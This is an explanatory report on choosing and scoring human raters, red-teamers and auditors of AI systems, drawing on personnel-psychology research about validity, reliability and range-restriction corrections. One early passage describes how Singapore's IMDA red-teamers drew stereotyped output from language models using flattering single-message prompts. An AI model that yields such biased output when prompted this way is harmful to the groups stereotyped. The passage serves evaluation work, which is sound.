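# Selecting human raters, auditors and red-teamers: which attributes predict good judgement

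## What judgement quality is and how a predictor of it is measured

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems rely on people to compare a system's answers during training, search it for harmful behaviour before release, and check the developer's claims about its safety. These tasks require judgement, and some people do them much better than others. An employer has to choose among applicants before seeing any of them work. Psychologists who study hiring have long faced the same problem in other occupations. They use "predictor" for anything measured before hiring and "criterion" for the later performance it should forecast. Here the criterion is judgement quality, meaning how good a person's judgements are by some stated measure. The measure needs stating because the same person can score well on one and poorly on another.

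### Three kinds of judge

A rater labels, scores or compares outputs. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, describe a typical task at the chip company NVIDIA. The rater reads a conversation and two possible answers to its last message, then picks a number from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale has no zero for a tie, but the rater can declare both answers invalid. The rater also writes one or two sentences to justify the number. Raters may search the internet but may not use chatbots. Over 6,400 people took part. Each pair of answers required three to five independent ratings, and the published data cover some 40,000 pairs. NVIDIA used the data to train reward models, which learn to predict the answer people prefer. Developers then use these models to steer a chatbot's training.

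A red-teamer deliberately searches a system for harmful or unintended behaviour. In November 2024 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) asked 54 experts on language and culture from nine Asian countries to get four language models to produce biased stereotypes (IMDA, *Stress-testing AI*, 2025). The experts wrote as ordinary users would, in English and in their regional languages. Flattering questions, such as which South Korean province has the prettiest people, worked well. In half a day the experts collected 1,335 successful prompts by IMDA's count, and 86% of them needed only one message. Red-teamers need not be experts. *Reality Check* (2025) describes public red-teaming, in which people with no training in attacks look for everyday failures that specialists may not think of.

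An auditor examines an organisation or system against stated criteria and reports an independent conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for outsiders who verify a developer's safety and security claims with deep access to non-public information. For example, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's argument, made in a risk report, that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey on use of the model. METR's reviewers objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and noticed that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing response as a negative one. They called the evidence inadequate but accepted the conclusion, because later evidence, including METR's own tests, supported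 it. More of this work is coming. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has agreed to give METR and three other organisations access to unfinished models, source code and staff.

### Four ways to score a judge

The most direct method is to give people items with known answers and count how many they get right, but the score is only as reliable as the answer key. In *Play Favorites* (2025), a paper on AI systems that grade other AI systems, experts rated each item three times, and any rating from the lowest to the highest of the three counted as correct. By that standard, ordinary annotators were 87% accurate on whether answers were complete, yet the correlation between their average ratings and the experts' was only 0.47. If the accepted range is wide enough, almost any rating counts as correct. Items with secure answers also tend to be easier, so a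 rater who does well on them may still fail on the hard cases for which the employer wanted a human.

When there is no answer key, researchers usually compare a person's judgements with those of a panel of experts. They often report agreement as kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. But experts also disagree with each other. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), two experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.48, while two AI judges agreed with the experts at 0.59 and 0.55. The researchers rightly decline to call the AI judges superior, because a consistent judge can agree with the members of an inconsistent panel more than they agree with each other, without knowing anything they don't. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026) reports a worse case, in which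 the experts' quality ratings were too unreliable to be a sensible standard for ranking raters. The reliability of those ratings was negative, and the gap between the two AI set-ups under study was smaller than the average disagreement between experts over the same output.

Inel, Draws and Aroyo (2023) point out in *Collect, Measure, Repeat* that even high agreement shows consistency rather than quality, and that a majority vote can discard a correct answer that only a few people gave. Agreement figures also depend on which ratings researchers discard first. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.89 after keeping only the three closest ratings for each pair and dropping pairs on which even those three differed widely. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, reanalysed ratings that 15 trained raters had given to news summaries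 for OpenAI. Without such filtering, and on a different task, kappa ranged from 0.31 to 0.50. Some raters were consistently lenient and others consistently severe. A severe rater who ranks the summaries correctly appears to have poor judgement if the employer counts exact matches, but good judgement if the employer uses correlation. An analyst can estimate the severity and subtract it afterwards.

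Some judgements can be checked against events, as when a forecaster predicts an election. This works less well for judgements about AI systems. Researchers interviewed for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) think that assessments often cannot predict how a system will behave in the real world, so a bad outcome may reflect the state of the science more than the skill of the assessor. Rare outcomes are of little use for telling good judges from bad ones. METR's reviewers agreed that a catastrophe was very unlikely, and years without one would fit a careful review and a careless one about equally well. A sound warning can also look mistaken if the developer fixes the problem before it causes harm.

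Red-teamers and auditors produce findings, which an employer can count once somebody has confirmed them. A simple count rewards twenty versions of one trick, so IMDA also gave points for range of topics, depth of analysis and originality, as well as for getting many harmful replies out of few prompts. Other people then had to decide which replies were harmful, which took a lot of time and required fluency in two languages. A count of valid findings therefore depends on somebody else's judgement, with all the problems of panels. It also doesn't show what share of a system's flaws were found, and it gives every finding the same weight. In METR's review, the miscounted survey response would count as much as the much more damaging point that the survey was weak evidence about risk.

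### Checkable and contested questions

All of these methods assume that one answer is better than another. That is true of checkable questions, such as whether a summary invents a fact. On contested questions, competent people disagree because their values or backgrounds differ. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot "I'm struggling with a loss". Some users want a reply that affirms their faith, and others want a secular one. In the study, 15,000 people in five countries chose among replies to everyday prompts, and preferences varied widely within every country. An employer who marked the religious choice as an error would be selecting raters for their secularism.

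Experts can also disagree with one another. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies to mental health messages on eight scales, after 90 minutes of joint practice. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in the ratings that comes from differences between the replies. For a single psychiatrist, it ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the scales, below 0.40, a common minimum for acceptable agreement. The psychiatrists disagreed more over replies about suicide and self-harm than over those about attention disorders.

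The lowest figure came from the scale for boundaries and disclaimers, and the psychiatrists explained why in interviews. One gave high marks only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Few replies did, and this psychiatrist gave 92% of all replies a 2 out of 5. Another was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and did not claim to be giving therapy. The strict psychiatrist applied a defensible rule very consistently, but would look like a bad rater if scored against the panel's average.

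Jafari and colleagues conclude that better measurement cannot resolve such differences. That seems too strong for the disclaimer, because a developer could require one in every reply, and raters could then check whether it is there. The developer would have made the value judgement in place of the rater. Low agreement alone does not show whether a question is checkable or contested, because unclear guidelines and unqualified raters also produce it, as Inel and colleagues note. The distinction matters for selection because it makes sense to hire the most accurate people for checkable questions, while for contested ones the employer has to decide whose views should count.

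### Validity

Validity is the correlation between a predictor and the criterion. It is 0 when the predictor is useless and 1 when it predicts perfectly. Suppose an employer tests two applicants, drawn at random, and hires the one with the higher score. With a useless test, the employer gets the better judge half the time. A validity of 0.1 raises that to only 53%, 0.3 to 60%, and 0.5 to 67%. These figures assume that scores and judgement quality jointly follow the bell curve, in which case the chance of hiring the better judge is ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, where *r* is the validity.

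The chances are higher when the two scores are far apart. If one applicant scored a standard deviation above the average and the other a standard deviation below it, the three chances rise to 56%, 67% and 79%.

Published validities often come from people already in the job, who vary less than the applicants did. This range restriction lowers the correlation between predictor and criterion. Noise in the criterion also lowers it, and this noise can be large in studies of raters.

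### Reliability and attenuation

Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that is real difference between people and not measurement noise. The intraclass correlations in the psychiatrists' study describe how well one rating separates one AI reply from another. A hiring study needs to know how well a score separates one rater from another. If the predictor itself is free of error, then

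observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the criterion).

If a test's true correlation with judgement quality is 0.40 and the criterion used to measure that quality has a reliability of 0.36, the expected observed correlation is 0.40 × √0.36 = 0.24. Psychologists call this shrinkage attenuation.

A reliability of 0.36 does not require a badly run study. Imagine raters whose true accuracy averages 80%, with a standard deviation of 6.6 percentage points, so that about two thirds of them lie between 73% and 87%. A researcher scores each of them on 20 items with known answers. Luck alone then moves a rater's score by about 9 points in a typical case, which is more than the real spread between raters, and the reliability comes out at 0.36. More items reduce the luck:

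| Items scored per rater | Reliability of the accuracy score | Observed correlation (true value 0.40) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 40 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| 80 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| 200 | 0.85 | 0.37 |

A test can therefore look useless because the researchers scored rater quality on too few items. In a study of 50 raters, a correlation must reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the researchers observe 0.24, they may report that the test does not predict performance, even though its true correlation is a respectable 0.40. If they had given each rater 80 items, the correlation would most likely have been significant.

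Researchers who know the reliability can run the formula backwards and divide 0.24 by 0.6 to recover the 0.40. Any error in the reliability estimate carries over to the result, and an underestimate makes the corrected correlation too high. If a test shows no correlation with scores from 200 items in a large sample, the cause is probably the lack of a true correlation rather than attenuation. Adding items also doesn't correct a faulty answer key, and only measures more precisely how well each rater reproduces the key's mistakes.

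### What an employer can measure beforehand

The candidate predictors fall into five families. Experience and credentials are the easiest to check, because an employer can read them off a CV. Wang and colleagues required a relevant degree for science questions and software engineering experience for coding questions, and they credit strict recruitment for part of their high agreement. But agreement was 0.894 on science and 0.897 on code, about the same as the 0.896 on general questions, which had no such requirement. The comparison gives no evidence that credentials helped, but it doesn't show that they are worthless, because the tasks differ and the filtering raised all three figures.

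In a work sample test, the applicant does part of the job, such as rating twenty pairs of answers, and is scored by fixed rules. Job knowledge tests cover the facts and methods the job requires. Cognitive ability tests measure general reasoning and learning ability. Personality questionnaires mostly measure the Big Five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness.

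The remaining family is thinking style and attitudes. The best-known thinking style is actively open-minded thinking, the disposition to look for evidence against one's own view and revise it. Attitudes include moral and political values. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier work in which raters' moral values predicted their safety labels better than demographic groups did. Such a result is about which label a person will choose, and on a contested question it is not evidence of how well that person judges.

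## Hiring research: which tests predict job performance

Psychologists have spent more than a century testing how well hiring methods predict performance in ordinary jobs. For many years they relied on one paper, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's *The validity and utility of selection methods in personnel psychology* (1998). It gave the validity, or correlation with job performance, of 19 predictors, mostly from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Cognitive ability tests had a validity of 0.51, and Schmidt and Hunter judged every other method by how much it improved predictions when combined with these tests.

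Sackett, Zhang and colleagues reviewed this evidence along with newer meta-analyses in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), and concluded that most of the figures were too high. Their follow-up paper, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), updated a few values and explained the consequences for employers.

| Predictor | Schmidt and Hunter (1998) | Sackett and colleagues (2022, updated 2023) | Average correlation before corrections | Middle 80% of settings |
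|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.18 to 0.66 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.23 to 0.57 |
| Biodata, empirically keyed | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.26 to 0.50 |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.21 to 0.45 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.13 to 0.49 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.05 to 0.57 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.02 to 0.40 |
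| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.13 | −0.01 to 0.39 |
| Extraversion | not included | 0.11 | 0.08 | −0.06 to 0.28 |
| Agreeableness | not included | 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.08 to 0.28 |
| Emotional stability | not included | 0.09 | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.19 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.06 | −0.07 to 0.21 |
| Openness | not included | 0.06 | 0.04 | −0.03 to 0.15 |

The last column shows the revised validity plus or minus 1.28 standard deviations, calculated after the researchers removed the variation expected from chance. Validity should fall below the range in a tenth of workplaces and above it in another tenth.

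Biodata questionnaires ask about an applicant's past. Empirically keyed ones weight each answer by how strongly it correlated with good performance among earlier employees. When experts decide which answers should count instead, the validity is only 0.22. Integrity tests ask about honesty and attitudes to rule-breaking.

The four best predictors are all specific to the job. Structured interviews, job knowledge tests and work samples, for example, cover something the employee will do or need to know, while ability and personality tests measure general traits. In the meta-analysis of job knowledge tests that Sackett and colleagues used, tests made for the job predicted performance better. The average uncorrected correlation was 0.31 in the 59 studies that used such tests, compared with 0.22 across all 164 studies, some of which used tests irrelevant to the job, such as a mechanical test for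 stenographers.

Years of experience rank second from the bottom. Schmidt and Hunter put the correlation between years of education and job performance at 0.10, and Sackett and colleagues had too little information to check that figure. An employer who sorts CVs by years of experience and education is therefore relying on two of the weakest predictors in the literature. Neither summary covers professional certificates or actively open-minded thinking.

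### How a correction for range restriction works

Suppose a company hires the top half of its applicants on a test and later correlates their scores with their performance. The low scorers are missing, and the standard deviation of scores among the people it hired is only 0.60 of what it was among the applicants. Researchers try to undo the effect of this range restriction on the correlation with a formula:

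corrected correlation = *r* × *U* / √(1 + *r*²(*U*² − 1)).

Here *r* is the correlation among employees, and *U* is the applicants' standard deviation on the test divided by the employees'. If *r* is 0.25 and *U* is 1.5, the corrected correlation is 0.36. If *U* is 1.1, it is 0.27. The correction raises the correlation by almost half in the first case and by less than a tenth in the second, so the result depends heavily on *U*, which researchers often don't have.

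Strictly, this version of the formula applies only when the employer hired on the test alone. Other versions cover hiring on other criteria, but all versions need an estimate of how much hiring narrowed the range of scores.

The 1998 figure for cognitive ability shows how much the estimate of range restriction can matter. It came from Hunter's 1983 analysis of studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery, which the US Employment Service used to match people to jobs. In jobs of medium complexity, the average correlation between ability scores and supervisors' ratings was 0.28. Hunter took the reliability of the ratings to be 0.60, and dividing by √0.60 raised the correlation to 0.36. Correcting for range restriction with a *U* of 1.5 then raised it to 0.51. (The formula gives 0.50 from these rounded inputs.) The correction for range restriction therefore accounted for 0.15 of the total increase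 of 0.23.

### Why the corrections were too large

Nobody in those studies was hired based on their test score. About 80% of the studies tested people who were already employed, and the rest tested applicants but kept the scores from the employer. Hunter had no data on applicants for each job, so he pooled employees from all the jobs and used the spread of their scores instead. Scores vary more in a pool that runs from labourers to technicians than among applicants for any one of those jobs. Sackett and colleagues point to a later set of 264 studies, run in the same way, in which *U* was only 1.06.

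They also show mathematically why *U* should usually be small among current employees. Imagine that a company hired on an interview, and a researcher later gives the employees an ability test. The interview narrowed the spread of ability only to the extent that good interviewees also tend to be able. If the applicants' standard deviation is set at 1 on both measures, the employees' standard deviation on the test is

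√(1 − *c*²(1 − *s*²)),

where *c* is the correlation between interview and test among applicants, and *s* is the standard deviation of interview scores among the people the company hired. If it hired the top half, *s* is 0.60. With a *c* of 0.50, the employees' standard deviation on the test is 0.92, which makes *U* 1.09. Even if the company hired only the top tenth, *U* would be about 1.12. Sackett and colleagues searched for correlations between different kinds of hiring test and found none much above 0.50. To get Hunter's 1.5, an employer would have to select on something that correlated at about 0.8 with the ability test and hire only the top 5%.

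Across meta-analyses, about 80% of studies tested current employees. The share was 98% for work samples and 74% for interviews. Researchers can calculate *U* directly only if they have applicants' scores, which come from the minority of studies that tested applicants. Meta-analysts typically averaged *U* over that minority and applied the average to every study. This means they also corrected the results for current employees for any narrowing of scores caused by hiring applicants on the test, even though those employees had never been selected on it.

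A 2003 European meta-analysis of ability tests had values of *U* for 20 of its 120 studies, with an average of 1.61. Using that average to correct all 120 studies, and also correcting for unreliable ratings, raised the average correlation from 0.29 to 0.62, although 78% of the studies were of current employees.

For more than half of the studies that the European analysis used for *U*, the researchers had only a hiring rate. They estimated *U* from that rate by assuming that the employer had hired on the ability test alone. Sackett and colleagues checked this method on 174 American colleges, for which they had the admission test scores of applicants and students. The colleges made offers to 62% of applicants on average, which implies a *U* of 1.54, but the actual average was 1.2 because colleges look at more than test scores.

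A 2014 meta-analysis estimated a validity of 0.70 for structured interviews, partly because the researchers assumed that employers had hired 5% of applicants. The researchers made this assumption because they had no information about how the employees in the studies had originally been chosen.

Sackett and colleagues made no correction where they had no sound basis for one, and they accept that this will sometimes leave a validity estimate too low. To see how far off they might be, they calculated that the validity of ability tests would rise from 0.31 to 0.36 if every study had involved hiring the top 5% on something that correlated at 0.50 with the ability test, and if supervisors' ratings had a reliability of 0.52 rather than 0.60.

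### Falls with other causes

Dropping the correction for range restriction explains only some of the changes in the table. For cognitive ability, it lowers the figure from 0.51 to 0.36, and including jobs of every complexity and newer studies lowers it further to 0.31. For structured interviews, dropping the correction lowers the 1998 figure to 0.37, and newer data then raise it to 0.42. For unstructured interviews, dropping the correction lowers the figure from 0.38 to 0.27, and newer data lower it again to 0.19.

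The estimated validity of work samples fell the most, because the figure came from a new source and not because of any change in correcting for range restriction. Schmidt and Hunter took their figure from a narrative review published in 1974. Sackett and colleagues replaced it with one from a meta-analysis of 54 studies, in which the average correlation was 0.26, or 0.33 after correction for unreliable performance measures.

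The figure for experience fell because the old one was based on how long employees had been in their current job. People who have done a job for five years may well do it better than people who started last month, but an employer needs to know whether experience gained elsewhere predicts performance after hiring. A 2019 meta-analysis of relevant experience gained before hiring found a validity of 0.07.

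The figure for integrity tests, 0.31, is the least trustworthy of the revised validity estimates. It is the average of two meta-analyses, each covering about 7,000 job applicants, that put the validity at 0.44 and 0.18. Sackett and a colleague tried to explain the difference but couldn't. An employer who relies on the average is assuming that the true validity lies midway between the two results.

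### The case for larger corrections

Oh, Le and Roth objected in the *Journal of Applied Psychology* that range restriction among current employees can be substantial. Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023) point out in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction* that a lack of data on applicants does not show that there was no restriction. Where data exist, employees' standard deviation averages about 0.90 of the unrestricted one on personality tests but about 0.70 on ability tests. If these figures are right, not correcting for restriction puts ability tests at a much greater disadvantage than personality tests.

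The difference is large enough to decide the dispute. A ratio of 0.70 means a *U* of 1.43. With that value, the formula above raises the revised validity from 0.31 to 0.42, level with structured interviews. If the test's reliability is 0.80, the version of the formula for people hired on something other than the test gives about 0.53, slightly more than Schmidt and Hunter's original figure.

The critics also have evidence against the claim that hiring narrows the range of test scores much more in studies of applicants than in studies of employees. If it did, the uncorrected correlations should be lower in studies of applicants. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* (Cucina and Hayes, 2023) cites a large meta-analysis of clerical jobs in which these correlations averaged 0.23 in studies of applicants and 0.21 in studies of employees.

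Sackett and colleagues reply that they never denied that restriction among employees can be large. It can be large if the employer hired a tenth of applicants or fewer using a measure that correlated above 0.70 with the test, but they find it implausible that the average study in the meta-analyses met those conditions.

The reply looks stronger than the objection, though the matter is not settled. Similar correlations in the two kinds of study suggest that restriction is about equal in both, but it could be small in both or large in both. Few employers hire on one test alone, so restriction may be modest even in studies of applicants. Calculating a ratio such as 0.70 also requires the spread of applicants' scores, or a substitute for it, which most studies of employees lack.

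Better data on how widely applicants' scores vary would settle the question. Sackett and colleagues suggest that researchers who test a company's employees also test its current applicants, without using the scores to hire. Oh and colleagues propose public databases of applicants' scores. Until those exist, they would estimate the spread of scores among applicants for a job by taking the spread among applicants across the national workforce and reducing it by about 10%. Sackett himself found a difference of that size between the two spreads in 1994.

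Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, raises a separate objection, that ability predicts performance better in complex jobs than in simple ones. The 0.51 estimate was for jobs of medium complexity and the 0.31 estimate is for all jobs, so he argues that the two are not comparable. He is right about the mismatch, but its effect is small. In the same set of early studies, the average correlation was 0.28 for medium-complexity jobs and 0.25 for all jobs. After correction for unreliable ratings, these become 0.36 and 0.32, so complexity accounts for about 0.04 of the 0.20 fall. The objection matters more when hiring auditors of AI companies, because auditors' work there is much more complex than the average job in these studies.

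Kulikowski also argues that people tend to move into jobs that suit their ability, which narrows the range of ability within each job whether or not the employer uses a test. Cucina and Hayes, who are on the same side of the dispute, doubt that people sort themselves this way, because people are poor at estimating their own ability. Even if they do, much of the sorting happens before they apply. An employer chooses only among applicants, so a correction should restore the range of ability among applicants, not in the whole population.

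### Ability tests in this century

The studies behind Hunter's estimate are all more than 50 years old. Sackett and colleagues report a newer meta-analysis, first presented as a conference poster, of 113 studies from this century. The average correlation between ability and overall job performance was 0.16, or 0.23 after correcting for unreliable ratings and range restriction. The corrected figure would move ability tests from fifth to twelfth among the predictors.

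In *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability*, Sackett, Demeke and colleagues (2023) enlarged the analysis to 153 samples and 40,740 people. The uncorrected average was again 0.16, and the corrected average was 0.22.

The uncorrected correlation also fell, from 0.24 in the older studies to 0.16, so the dispute over corrections cannot easily explain this result. Employers may have become more selective, which would lower the correlation, but the poster suggests that work itself has changed. Manufacturing jobs dominated the older studies, and supervisors could judge those workers by the quantity and quality of their output. More people now work in teams, and supervisors also consider whether they cooperate and help colleagues, which depends less on ability.

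Cucina and Hayes find this paradoxical because jobs have become more complex, so ability should predict performance better than it used to. The finding and the rise in complexity could both be real if ability matters more for doing the tasks but the tasks count for less in the supervisor's rating. The meta-analysis cannot show whether that happened, since it covers only overall performance.

An employer choosing between two random applicants would pick the better one 67% of the time using a test that correlates 0.51 with job performance, but 57% of the time if the correlation is 0.23.

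### Differences between workplaces

Structured interviews have the highest average validity, but it varies widely between settings, from 0.18 to 0.66 across the middle 80%. At the bottom of that range, a structured interview predicts job performance about as well as an average unstructured one.

Part of the variation comes from using one name for many different methods. Two companies can both say they run structured interviews when one based its questions on a careful study of the job and the other only asked everyone the same questions. How well a method is carried out also matters. In assessment centres, where trained observers watch candidates do simulated work, validity is higher when the observers include both psychologists and managers than when they include only one group. Studies also differ in the kind of job and in what supervisors rated.

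A cautious employer might compare tests by the bottom of their range instead of the average. Empirically keyed biodata then rank first, at 0.26, but they take a long time to develop and need a large sample of earlier employees, which a company hiring its first ten red-teamers won't have. Job knowledge tests, at 0.23, and work samples, at 0.21, also rank above structured interviews. Both suit only applicants who already have the skills, so they are of little use to an employer who plans to train people from scratch.

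Asking people how they behave at work instead of in general is an easier way to make personality questionnaires more predictive. The validity of conscientiousness rises from 0.21 to 0.25, with almost no variation between settings, and that of emotional stability rises from 0.09 to 0.23. The work-specific figures come from about 20 studies each, far fewer than for general questionnaires.

### Combining several tests

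Employers rarely rely on one test, and a combination can predict performance better than any single test in it. Sackett and colleagues combined six predictors: cognitive ability, biodata, conscientiousness, structured interviews, integrity tests and situational judgement tests, which ask what a person should or would do in a described work situation. They weighted the six to predict performance as well as possible, once using the older validity estimates and once using their own.

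With the older validity estimates, the combination of methods had a validity of 0.66, and leaving out the ability test cut it to 0.46. With the newer estimates, leaving it out cut validity only from 0.61 to 0.56. The weight on ability fell from 0.40 to 0.23, while the weights on biodata and integrity tests rose. The structured interview's weight barely changed, from 0.38 to 0.39. The newer estimates therefore make it reasonable to leave out the ability test, particularly as ability tests produce larger average differences between Black and White applicants than the other methods do.

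The new calculation, however, depends on the revised validities, including the uncertain one for integrity tests, and the critics would give ability tests a higher validity. An employer who drops the ability test may also still be selecting for ability indirectly. Cucina and Hayes calculate an average correlation of 0.50 between ability and job knowledge tests, so hiring the applicants who do best on job knowledge tests will tend to bring in the more able ones.

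### Job performance and accuracy of judgement

All these validities are for overall job performance, usually measured by a supervisor's rating. Sackett and colleagues acknowledge that it is often unclear what the supervisors considered. Some gave a single overall mark without instructions on what to include. A rating may cover the quality of someone's work, helpfulness to colleagues and good conduct, in unknown proportions. Supervisors also disagree with each other, and the reliability of one supervisor's rating averages 0.61 for ordinary jobs and 0.46 for managers.

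How performance is measured can change which tests look useful. Cucina and Hayes reanalysed older studies in which researchers had measured performance in two ways. Ability correlated at 0.27 with supervisors' ratings and at 0.49 with hands-on tests, in which employees carried out parts of their job while somebody scored them. Both figures are corrected for unreliability in the performance measure but not for range restriction.

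The contrast was even bigger in a large US Army project. After correction for range restriction, ability correlated at 0.15 with a factor based on ratings by supervisors and peers, and at 0.63 with technical proficiency. The second correlation was probably inflated, however, because the proficiency score included written tests of job knowledge, and people who do well on one written test tend to do well on another.

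Sackett and colleagues attribute such differences to effort. A soldier who has to repair a radio in front of an examiner will try hard, so the result shows his best work. A supervisor's rating reflects months of work, in which motivation also matters, so ability should predict the rating less well. Cucina and Hayes are not convinced that hands-on tests show only maximum effort. In the Army data, temperament predicted technical proficiency (0.26) better than it predicted ratings (0.18), which would be odd if everyone had tried equally hard on the tests.

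Scoring a rater against items with known answers is closer to a hands-on test than to a supervisor's rating. The revised figure for ability may therefore be too low for raters, at least on short tests that they take seriously, though it may be about right for someone who labels hundreds of answers a day with nobody watching. The figures for interviews and personality could be too high, since a pleasant and reliable employee can earn a good rating from a supervisor who never checks the labels.

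## Interviewers and assessors: who judges other people accurately

Some psychologists have scored the accuracy of people's judgements directly instead of relying on a supervisor's opinion. Most of this work concerns people who judge other people, such as interviewers, managers who appraise their staff, and assessors who watch candidates do simulated work. De Kock, Lievens and Born (2018) reviewed 54 such studies from 1927 to 2017 in *The profile of the ‘Good Judge’ in HRM* (human resource management). Each study compared some characteristic of the judges, such as their intelligence or personality, with the quality of their ratings. This is the closest hiring research comes to the question of whom to employ as a rater, although these judges assessed people, not AI systems.

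### How researchers score accuracy

In a typical experiment, participants watch recordings of several people at work or in an interview and rate each of them on a set of scales. Experts rate the same people, and researchers treat the experts' ratings as "true scores". Accuracy is usually the correlation between a participant's ratings and the true scores.

A single correlation combines several skills. Suppose a manager rates five employees on planning, teamwork and sales. She may get the general level of the ratings right, or rank the employees correctly overall. She may know that the group is better at sales than at planning. She may notice that one employee plans unusually well for someone who is otherwise weak. In 1955 the psychologist Lee Cronbach proposed a separate index for each of these four skills, the last of which he called differential accuracy, and 21 of the studies used his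 indices. People can be good at one skill and poor at another, so two studies of the same trait may disagree because they measured different kinds of accuracy.

Researchers sometimes measure accuracy against people's descriptions of themselves rather than an expert's opinion. Christiansen and colleagues (2005), whose experiment is in the review, had students rate the personalities of acquaintances, who later filled in personality questionnaires about themselves. A student who saw through an acquaintance's flattering self-image would have been scored as less accurate.

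### Intelligence and personality

De Kock and colleagues pooled the results for the characteristics that enough researchers had studied:

| Characteristic of the judge | Studies | People | Average correlation with accuracy | Middle 80% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispositional reasoning | 8 | 1,144 | 0.31 | 0.21 to 0.41 |
| Cognitive ability | 14 | 1,645 | 0.18 | 0.05 to 0.31 |
| Openness | 8 | 1,087 | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 |
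| Agreeableness | 9 | 1,229 | 0.09 | 0.00 to 0.18 |
| Extraversion | 8 | 1,087 | 0.02 | −0.08 to 0.12 |
| Conscientiousness | 8 | 1,087 | 0.01 | no variation beyond chance |
| Emotional stability | 8 | 1,087 | −0.01 | no variation beyond chance |

Dispositional reasoning is understanding how personality traits show in behaviour, and in which situations. The 41 personality results average 0.04.

None of these figures is corrected for unreliable scores or range restriction, so the right comparison is with the uncorrected correlations between cognitive ability and job performance, which were 0.24 in the older studies and 0.16 in those from this century. Cognitive ability predicts accuracy in judging people about as well as it predicts job performance in general. An employer who used it to choose between two random applicants would pick the more accurate judge 56% of the time, compared with 60%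 for a test of dispositional reasoning.

The true correlations are probably higher, partly because accuracy scores based on a few recordings are noisy. If the scores' reliability were 0.50, to pick a figure for illustration, the 0.18 correlation for cognitive ability would become 0.25. De Kock and colleagues add that nearly all the participants were students, who vary less in intelligence than the general population, though that matters little to an employer whose applicants are all graduates.

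Individual studies disagree about how strongly intelligence predicts accuracy in judging people. Schneider and Bayroff found an average correlation of 0.54 among 400 people in 1953, while two studies from 2008 found essentially none. The relationship may also level off or reverse among the most intelligent raters. Smither and Reilly (1987) asked 90 people to watch videotapes of five workers and rate their performance. Moderately intelligent raters were more accurate than the least intelligent and generally more accurate than the most intelligent. De Kock and colleagues suggest that judging people takes a certain minimum of mental capacity, and that more adds little. That could explain a plateau but not a decline. With only 90 people spread over three levels of intelligence, the decline may be due to chance, so it is weak evidence for turning away highly intelligent applicants.

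The average correlation between personality and accuracy is 0.04, and correcting for a reliability of 0.50 would raise it only to 0.06. Some studies report larger correlations for particular traits. In one, domineering people (−0.30) and vindictive people (−0.27) were less accurate. But De Kock and colleagues warn that researchers in this field often test more than 30 traits against several measures of accuracy. Testing 30 traits against three measures produces 90 correlations, and four or five of those should be statistically significant even if personality has no effect.

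The correlations for openness and agreeableness are small but probably not zero. Openness tends to go with cognitive ability, which may explain some of its correlation of 0.10.

### Dispositional reasoning

Dispositional reasoning has three parts. Trait induction is knowing which traits a behaviour signals, for example that someone who plans a holiday with a spreadsheet is probably conscientious. Trait extrapolation is knowing which traits tend to occur together. Trait contextualisation is knowing how situations affect the expression of a trait. For example, a candidate who seems anxious in an important job interview may be a calm person, because most people are nervous in that situation.

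A test of this knowledge should predict interviewers' accuracy better than an intelligence test. To judge a candidate accurately, an interviewer has to notice what the candidate does and then work out what it means. Intelligence helps with handling a lot of information, but it doesn't supply the facts about people needed to interpret what they do. An interviewer who thinks a firm handshake shows honesty will reach the wrong conclusion however clever she is. This fits the general hiring research, in which tests specific to the job did best.

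Christiansen and colleagues found the strongest correlations between dispositional reasoning and accurate judgement. Their 122 students watched recorded answers to interview questions and judged the personalities of the speakers and of their own acquaintances. Dispositional reasoning correlated with the various measures of accuracy at 0.41 to 0.52, more strongly than intelligence or personality did. Powell (2008) later found weaker correlations of 0.34 among people without training and 0.22 among people with it. A partial replication by Powell and Bourdage in 2016 also found 0.22.

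The participants in these experiments judged personality, which is also the subject of the test. In 2015, De Kock, Lievens and Born used a more practical task, in which people rated candidates on the dimensions of a highly structured interview. Trait extrapolation correlated with accuracy at 0.33, contextualisation at 0.26 and induction at 0.14. The three parts also improved the prediction after the researchers controlled for intelligence, so the test measures more than intelligence.

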